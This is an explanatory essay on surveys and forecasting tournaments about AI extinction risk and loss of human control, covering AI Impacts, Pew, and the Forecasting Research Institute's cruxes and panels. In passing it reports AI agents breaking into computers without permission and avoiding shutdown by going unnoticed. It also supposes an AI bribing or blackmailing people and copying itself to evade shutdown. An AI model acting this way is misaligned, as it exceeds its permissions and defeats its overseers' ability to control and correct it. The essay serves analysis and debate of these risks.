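Field also asked how well people knew some terms from safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means. An AI that sorts parcels and one that designs drugs would both fail if someone switched them off, so each has a reason to prevent it. Among the respondents, 21 percent knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, which doesn't match his own definition of the figure.)

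Experts who knew AI safety terms worried more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that sceptics may doubt the danger more because they don't know the research than because they have read it and disagree.

But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger, which would produce the same pattern. The safety researchers, for example, probably chose their job because they were concerned and then learned its vocabulary. About 23 percent of respondents, or roughly 26 people if everyone answered, knew "scalable oversight", and 15 percent of them is about four. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, the figure for the others would be four in 19, or about 21 percent. That is still well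 below 41 percent, so safety researchers alone don't explain the link.

The people who worry knew slightly less than others about machine learning and engineering, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to suggest that they are afraid because they don't understand how the systems work. Field's data support that suggestion about as well as they support his own.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some support to the idea that concern comes first. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2 percent. The researchers were a different kind of group, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably arose because worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

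Field's survey also included a small experiment. He randomly assigned people to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If unfamiliarity keeps people from worrying, the warnings should have raised their concern. Opinions shifted slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. This counts only a little against Field's explanation, because five minutes of reading can't make anyone familiar with a subject. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per passage, so he could have detected only a large effect.

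A better test would be to offer a full course on AI safety to researchers with no special interest in it, choose at random who takes it first, and compare the two groups at the end. Until someone does this, both explanations remain plausible, and both could be partly right.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed far more people. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences, and analysed 1,580 replies.

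The survey asked respondents to estimate the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The average was higher, at about 18 percent, because a minority gave much larger figures. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

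This question combines human extinction and disempowerment. Two researchers who both answer 10 percent may have different outcomes in mind, one thinking almost entirely of extinction and the other of a future in which everyone survives under the rule of machines. The figure therefore doesn't show how likely researchers think a reversal of control is. It also excludes the milder version of gradual disempowerment, in which people grow richer while deciding less, unless a respondent considers that as bad as extinction.

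*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from AI able to outperform people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 percent of this group, or about a third of everyone surveyed, gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Like the person in Königs's thought experiment, they may expect a good result and still not count as optimists about AI.

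#### People using AI against other people

AI Impacts asked researchers how concerned they were about several AI risks over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83 percent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, such as faked videos. The share was 77 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and about 70 percent for authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. Fewer researchers, 46 percent, were as concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals.

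More of these researchers worry about people controlling other people through AI than about AI pursuing goals of its own. Some of Field's respondents made the same point when he asked about misconceptions. One wrote that the pressing risk is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another objected to the focus on rogue AI because slow harms to society, such as growing inequality, can accumulate even if no AI goes rogue. Both views are compatible with seeing AI as a tool in every sense.

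However, how much researchers worry about a risk can differ from what they forecast. A researcher may worry more about fake videos because they are already common, even if she thinks a rogue AI would be far worse. This may also explain why only 3 percent of respondents in another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, named an existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question.

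Surveyed researchers were split on whether slower AI development would be better. When AI Impacts asked what worldwide pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the present one. They agreed more on safety research, with 72 percent wanting more of it.

#### What the wording changes

These figures are less precise than they look, because answers can depend on how a question is worded. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, their combined answers gave an even chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be fully automated, the date was 2098. The two dates should be close together, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting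 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects of wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. An estimated 10 percent chance of catastrophe might also change considerably if the question were worded differently.

Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented in the sample, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for people to invite. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of such companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he considers absurdly high. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but they don't show how many, because Palisade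 Research, the non-profit that made the films, found people through its own contacts and many of them worked on safety.

AI Impacts also collected its answers before agents began breaking into real companies. The news outlet Cybernews polled researchers more recently, in early October 2026, but reached only 103. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, while 29 percent expected it to be bad. Nearly four in ten wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The poll therefore still found both hope and worry after that summer's incidents, but its questions differ too much from those of AI Impacts to show whether opinion had changed.

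### Control over AI in people's own lives

In 2025 Pew Research Center compared the views of American AI experts and the American public on AI's benefits and on whether people want a say in how, for example, a bank or an employer uses AI on them. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Fifteen percent of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 percent of the public.

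The two groups were much closer on control. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that government oversight would be too lax. So an expert can expect AI to benefit the country and still feel she has too little say over it. The report also found that experts thought people encounter AI more often than people themselves reported. If the experts are right, some people lack control partly because they don't notice when they are encountering AI.

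Pew and Elon University asked about control more directly in an older survey. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, they asked 540 technology developers, researchers and other specialists whether, by 2035, smart machines would be designed so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that affect their lives. In results published in 2023, 56 percent said no and 44 percent said yes. The respondents were not a random sample, so the narrow majority is weak evidence of what experts in general think. The question was also about design, which companies and governments control. Someone could answer no because she expects firms to keep control themselves, since that is more profitable, without believing that any machine will take it from them.

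The word "control" is just as ambiguous in polls of the public. About eight in ten American adults think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). One of them, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, expects self-driving trucks to run on his motorway day and night, and says he can do nothing to control it. He could lose his job to those trucks even if their owners had full control over them.

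## How forecasters weigh the two positions

The researchers who answer surveys know a great deal about AI, but hardly any of them have a track record in forecasting. Superforecasters are generalists who earned such a record by finishing near the top of forecasting tournaments with questions about wars, elections and prices.

Superforecasters typically start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, and adjust it for what is different about the new one. This method favours the optimist, because most technologies have a good record and none has wiped out humanity. AI specialists tend to give more weight to arguments that AI is unlike earlier inventions, which in effect rejects the optimist's comparison with past technologies.

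### The tournament of 2022

In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, began its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They estimated the chances of various disasters on their own, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments.

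| Median forecast for 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The specialists thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Specialists also gave higher probabilities for the other dangers, but the gap was widest for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months and good incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group changed the other's views much.

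Some critics thought the groups still disagreed because the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. Others complained that discussion declined over the months, or that too few of the specialists understood machine learning. If they were right, a longer debate with better-informed opponents should have brought the groups closer to agreement.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

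The Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project and its results.

Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

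For eight weeks the two sides read background material, argued on a private forum and met opponents one to one on video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. This was partly because the sceptics had extra reading and question sessions with specialists on AI risk.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept either the world's population below one million or its economic output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

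| Group median | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics' arguments explain little of the fall from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", having become less worried about extinction but no more confident that people would stay in control.

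The headline figures are therefore a poor guide to whether humans will stay in control. If machines made every important decision while people lived long and comfortable lives, that would not count as a catastrophe under this definition.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock either. In a final survey, each side could list most of the other's best arguments in terms the other side would have accepted. People who take part in adversarial collaborations often keep their views. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had tried the method reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

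### When AI would become the main force

One of the project's less famous questions describes something much closer to a reversal of control. The organisers asked when, if ever, participants expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". By then, AI would have at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

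The question doesn't specify how this would happen or whether it would be bad. AI could bring it about by persuading people, acting without permission, or taking over work until institutions no longer needed anyone. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily mind the result.

Only three of the eleven sceptics answered "never", so the median sceptic expected people to stay in charge for roughly 400 years and then lose that position. This matters for anyone who cites superforecasters to support the view that AI is just another tool, because most of these sceptics expected the reversal to come, but too late for anyone alive today to see it.

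The sceptics' date is surprising because both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant an 88 percent chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The sceptics had to explain why such an AI might take another 350 years to become the main force in the world.

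Sceptics gave several explanations in writing and in three follow-up calls. The last few percent of tasks may matter a great deal and still need people, much as self-driving cars have struggled with rare situations. AI may remain worse at physical work than at thinking, and gaining power over mines, farms and factories takes physical work. Developers may run short of useful training data. People may also build powerful AI but hardly use it, because it costs too much or because they decide against it. The median sceptic gave this last outcome a 20.4 percent chance by 2100, compared with 4 percent for the median concerned participant.

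Sceptics also described futures they found more likely than a catastrophe. In one, AI stays more like a tool than an agent and changes the world about as much as the internet did. In another, AI acts as an agent, but human institutions or other AIs keep it in check, as Ridley hopes. In a third, people and machines merge so gradually that nobody can say which displaced the other. Only the first fits the claim that AI is a tool like any other.

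The concerned participants expected a much shorter gap, arguing that an AI as good as human researchers would speed up AI research, so a far more capable system could follow soon. They also doubted that such a system would need robots. One pointed out that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. The persuasion experiments make this a little easier to believe, although in those experiments researchers had set the AI's aim.

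#### The next thousand years

The groups disagreed less when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and people's average rating of their lives falling below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
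| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to almost 40 percent rather than 30, because the medians of separate questions need not add up.)

The two groups disagreed far more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it would. An optimist can fairly say the timing matters, because people with two centuries to solve a problem are more likely to succeed than people with twenty years, but the sceptics presumably allowed for that when they gave their 30 percent estimate. Several of them found their own figures worrying, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

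The milder version of gradual disempowerment would not count here either.

### What would change a forecaster's mind

The project's main aim was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. The organisers wanted questions that would be answered by 2030, so that people could learn something about the risk long before 2100.

An invented example shows how a crux works. Nadia puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that by 2030 testers will find an AI that can hide from its owners. If they do, she will raise her forecast to 34 percent, and if they don't, she will lower it to 14 percent. Weighted by how likely each answer is, her future forecasts average

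0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 14 = 10.2 + 9.8 = 20 percent,

which is her forecast today. If the average came to 25 percent, she would be expecting to become more worried later, and she ought to raise her forecast now.

A question is a good crux for Nadia if both answers are reasonably likely and would lead her to very different forecasts. The sceptics' low forecasts limit how much they could expect to learn from such a question. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently think she has more than a 10 percent chance of later raising her forecast to 1 percent or above, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent forecast already contributes the full 0.1 percent.

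Resolving a crux can also bring two people's forecasts closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the probability of extinction at 1 percent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 percent. Both think extinction would be 90 percent likely if AI set off an enormous economic boom by 2030, and less than 1 percent likely otherwise. Alice gives the boom a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. Nearly all their disagreement is about whether the boom will happen, so it would disappear in 2030, when they would both know.

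Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. None they found worked nearly as well as Alice and Bob's boom.

#### The best crux they found

One of the strongest questions was whether METR, or a group with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can plan how to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources effectively, and evade attempts to shut them down outside a controlled setting.

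To measure how much this would help, the organisers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, which gave 121 pairs. The report calls the sceptic in the middle-ranked pair Blake and the concerned participant Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
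| Forecast if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15 percent, and Yael put it at 31.5 percent. The organisers used a compromise of about 22 percent. At that probability, the expected gap between the two forecasters after learning the answer is about 21.7 points, one point narrower than before. On the organisers' measure, which compares forecasts on a logarithmic scale, learning the answer should close about 5 percent of the gap.

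A yes would widen the disagreement between Yael and Blake, because it would alarm Yael much more than Blake. The expected agreement comes from the chance that testers find nothing for years and Yael becomes less worried. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent after a yes, but the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1 percent chance, compared with 25 percent from the median concerned participant.

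The concerned participants also disagreed among themselves about what a yes would mean. Some would be more worried, because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected. Others would be less worried, because testers would have caught the problem in time and governments might respond.

#### What happened in 2026

In the Hugging Face break-in, which METR investigated, the agents got into computers that nobody had given them access to. This is some evidence that AI can acquire resources, but much weaker evidence that it can copy itself, because the agents were all part of OpenAI's own test.

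The evidence about shutdown is mixed. OpenAI did not notice the agents for days, but it moved to contain them once it did, and in September it stopped another agent's training run. An agent can avoid shutdown by going unnoticed, but the question is whether it can resist people who are trying to stop it.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra are also evidence, since the crux allows tests that closely imitate real conditions. But none of these findings is a conclusion by METR or a similar group that models have all three abilities, so the question stays open, possibly until the end of 2030. Still, it would be odd to leave the chance of a yes at 1 percent after that summer.

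Another of the project's questions was whether developers would disable or destroy a system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed behaviour such as hacking or evading its developers' controls. The median sceptic gave this a 5 percent chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 30 percent. OpenAI's decisions to stop a run and shelve a model may come close, although a judge would have to decide whether stopping or shelving a system counts as disabling it. Even a clear yes would have raised the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe only to 0.2 percent.

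### Two ways of reasoning about the future

Events before 2030 explain so little of the disagreement that most of it must have other causes. One may be whom participants trusted. The sceptics would learn most from finding out that superforecasters had changed their minds, while the concerned group would learn most from a change of mind among AI alignment researchers, who study how to make an AI's goals match what people want. If three of five named researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25 to 6 percent, and the median sceptic's would stay the same.

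The groups also started from different default assumptions. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong before AI killed everyone, and that such a long series of failures was unlikely. Concerned participants made the same argument about survival, which they said would require many things to go right.

A forecaster's estimate of the risk can depend on whether they start with the failures needed for catastrophe or the successes needed for survival. To use invented numbers, if a catastrophe needs five separate failures and each has a 50 percent chance, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If survival needs three separate successes and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of survival is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, so the risk is about 49 percent. Neither of the assumed chances looks extreme on its own. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, which is doubtful,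 because a company that is careless about testing its AI will probably be careless about supervising it.

One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, noticed that the sceptics left this argument out when they listed the other side's best points. The sceptics may have understood each argument they were given but missed the assumption behind many of them.

Both groups also cited history. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that people react when a danger becomes visible. Concerned participants pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds that the sceptics generally thought the world more resilient, and that the groups disagreed about how well people could coordinate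 to regulate AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Another reader of the summary suggested that they have little choice, because anyone who expects a break from the past has to explain why it will come, while those who expect continuity can simply cite the past. A third reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them. He wrote that if such an argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough.

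His point is a good one, especially since superforecasters have less at stake. A safety researcher who is right about AI may be one of the most important people in history, and that could bias her. But the superforecasters earned their records on short-term questions. In one large project that tested them, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and the past is usually a good guide over such a short period. Their record is weaker evidence about whether a break with the past will come within eighty years.

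### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be scored. Participants predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The median superforecaster said 2035, and the median specialist said 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

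The Institute checked its participants' forecasts that year. Superforecasters had given this result a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent. Both groups had also underestimated AI's scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the superforecasters by more. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-range questions, which also covered subjects other than AI. The more accurate forecasters did not give clearly higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

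Suppose someone trusted both groups equally before the Olympiad result and then adjusted that trust based only on the result. The specialists had given it a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, a ratio of about 3.7, so the specialists' weight would rise from 50 to 79 percent. The weighted average of the two groups' forecasts of extinction by AI would then rise from 1.7 to 2.4 percent. This calculation gives a lot of weight to a single mathematics contest, and the estimate is still below the specialists' 3 percent.

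#### The panel in 2026

The Institute also surveys a panel of experts repeatedly and puts some of the same questions to superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results from April and May 2026. The surveys used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. A person who held both the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 percent.

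On this question, the superforecasters no longer seem to be the group that expects slower progress, although the participants and the definition differ from those of 2022. Even these dates may be too late, since the Institute said in another 2026 report that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

#### Whether this discredits the low estimates of risk

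Several sceptics based part of their case on timing, arguing that 2100 was too soon for an AI dangerous enough to kill everyone. That argument weakens if AI improves faster than they expected. A worried reader might go further and distrust their extinction forecasts altogether because they were wrong about mathematics.

But sceptics also gave low estimates because they doubted that AI would develop goals that made it want to kill people, and because they thought killing everyone would be extremely hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sceptic gave a 30 percent chance to a sufficiently capable AI by 2100 and a 1 in 300 chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Her overall estimate would be 0.1 percent. Raising the first figure to 90 percent would bring it to only 0.3 percent, still far below the concerned group's 20 percent.

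In the 2023 forecasts, the median sceptic would give the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe whether or not AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of faultless code by 2030. Participants disagreed about how very rapid economic growth would affect their estimates. If the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would expect a higher risk, eight a lower one and four no change. Some of the eight reasoned that people must be controlling powerful AI well if it was doing so much useful work.

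The errors about capabilities count more against the sceptics' date of 2450. That date rested partly on forecasts that AI would run short of data, struggle with the last few percent of tasks and spread slowly. Forecasters have recently got judgements like the first two wrong. A superforecaster who expects AGI in 2047 could still defend 2450, but she would have to rely more on slow adoption, physical work and people's willingness to keep capable machines out of positions of power.

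A single percentage also doesn't show how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The known star gives a one in six chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be as high as four in six. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance is the main form of uncertainty about AI risk, and that both numbers are useful to decision-makers. A sceptic who says 0.12 percent may mean that little solid evidence points to a catastrophe, not that she can rule out nearly all the ways one could happen. Many participants said they had little confidence in their figures.

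### Where two opposing camps agree

People with very different forecasts can still want the same precautions. One sceptic in the collaboration thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that AI would kill 60 percent of humanity, because both risks were far too high.

In November 2025, two well-known opposing camps tried to find common ground in a joint statement, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In one of its two endings, the AI wipes out humanity. The other camp, Narayanan and Kapoor, regards AI as a normal technology.

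Both sides moved somewhat away from the slogans associated with them. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until the arrival of what they called strong AGI, which would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, and that AI would matter at least as much as the internet either way. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI could exist and how quickly it would change the world.

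The two sides agreed more about control than their forecasts suggest. Both thought that nobody yet knows how to ensure an AI's goals match what people want, and that people should not let AI make important decisions or run critical systems. Both also supported more openness from AI companies, outside audits, and governments with enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing.

Five people wrote this statement, and they could accept it partly because it leaves the details open. A haulage firm that lets AI choose its routes may not think it has handed over an important decision, and competitors that copy it may not think so either. The two camps would probably disagree about which decisions are important, because one expects to have decades to correct a mistake and the other fears there may be only a few years.
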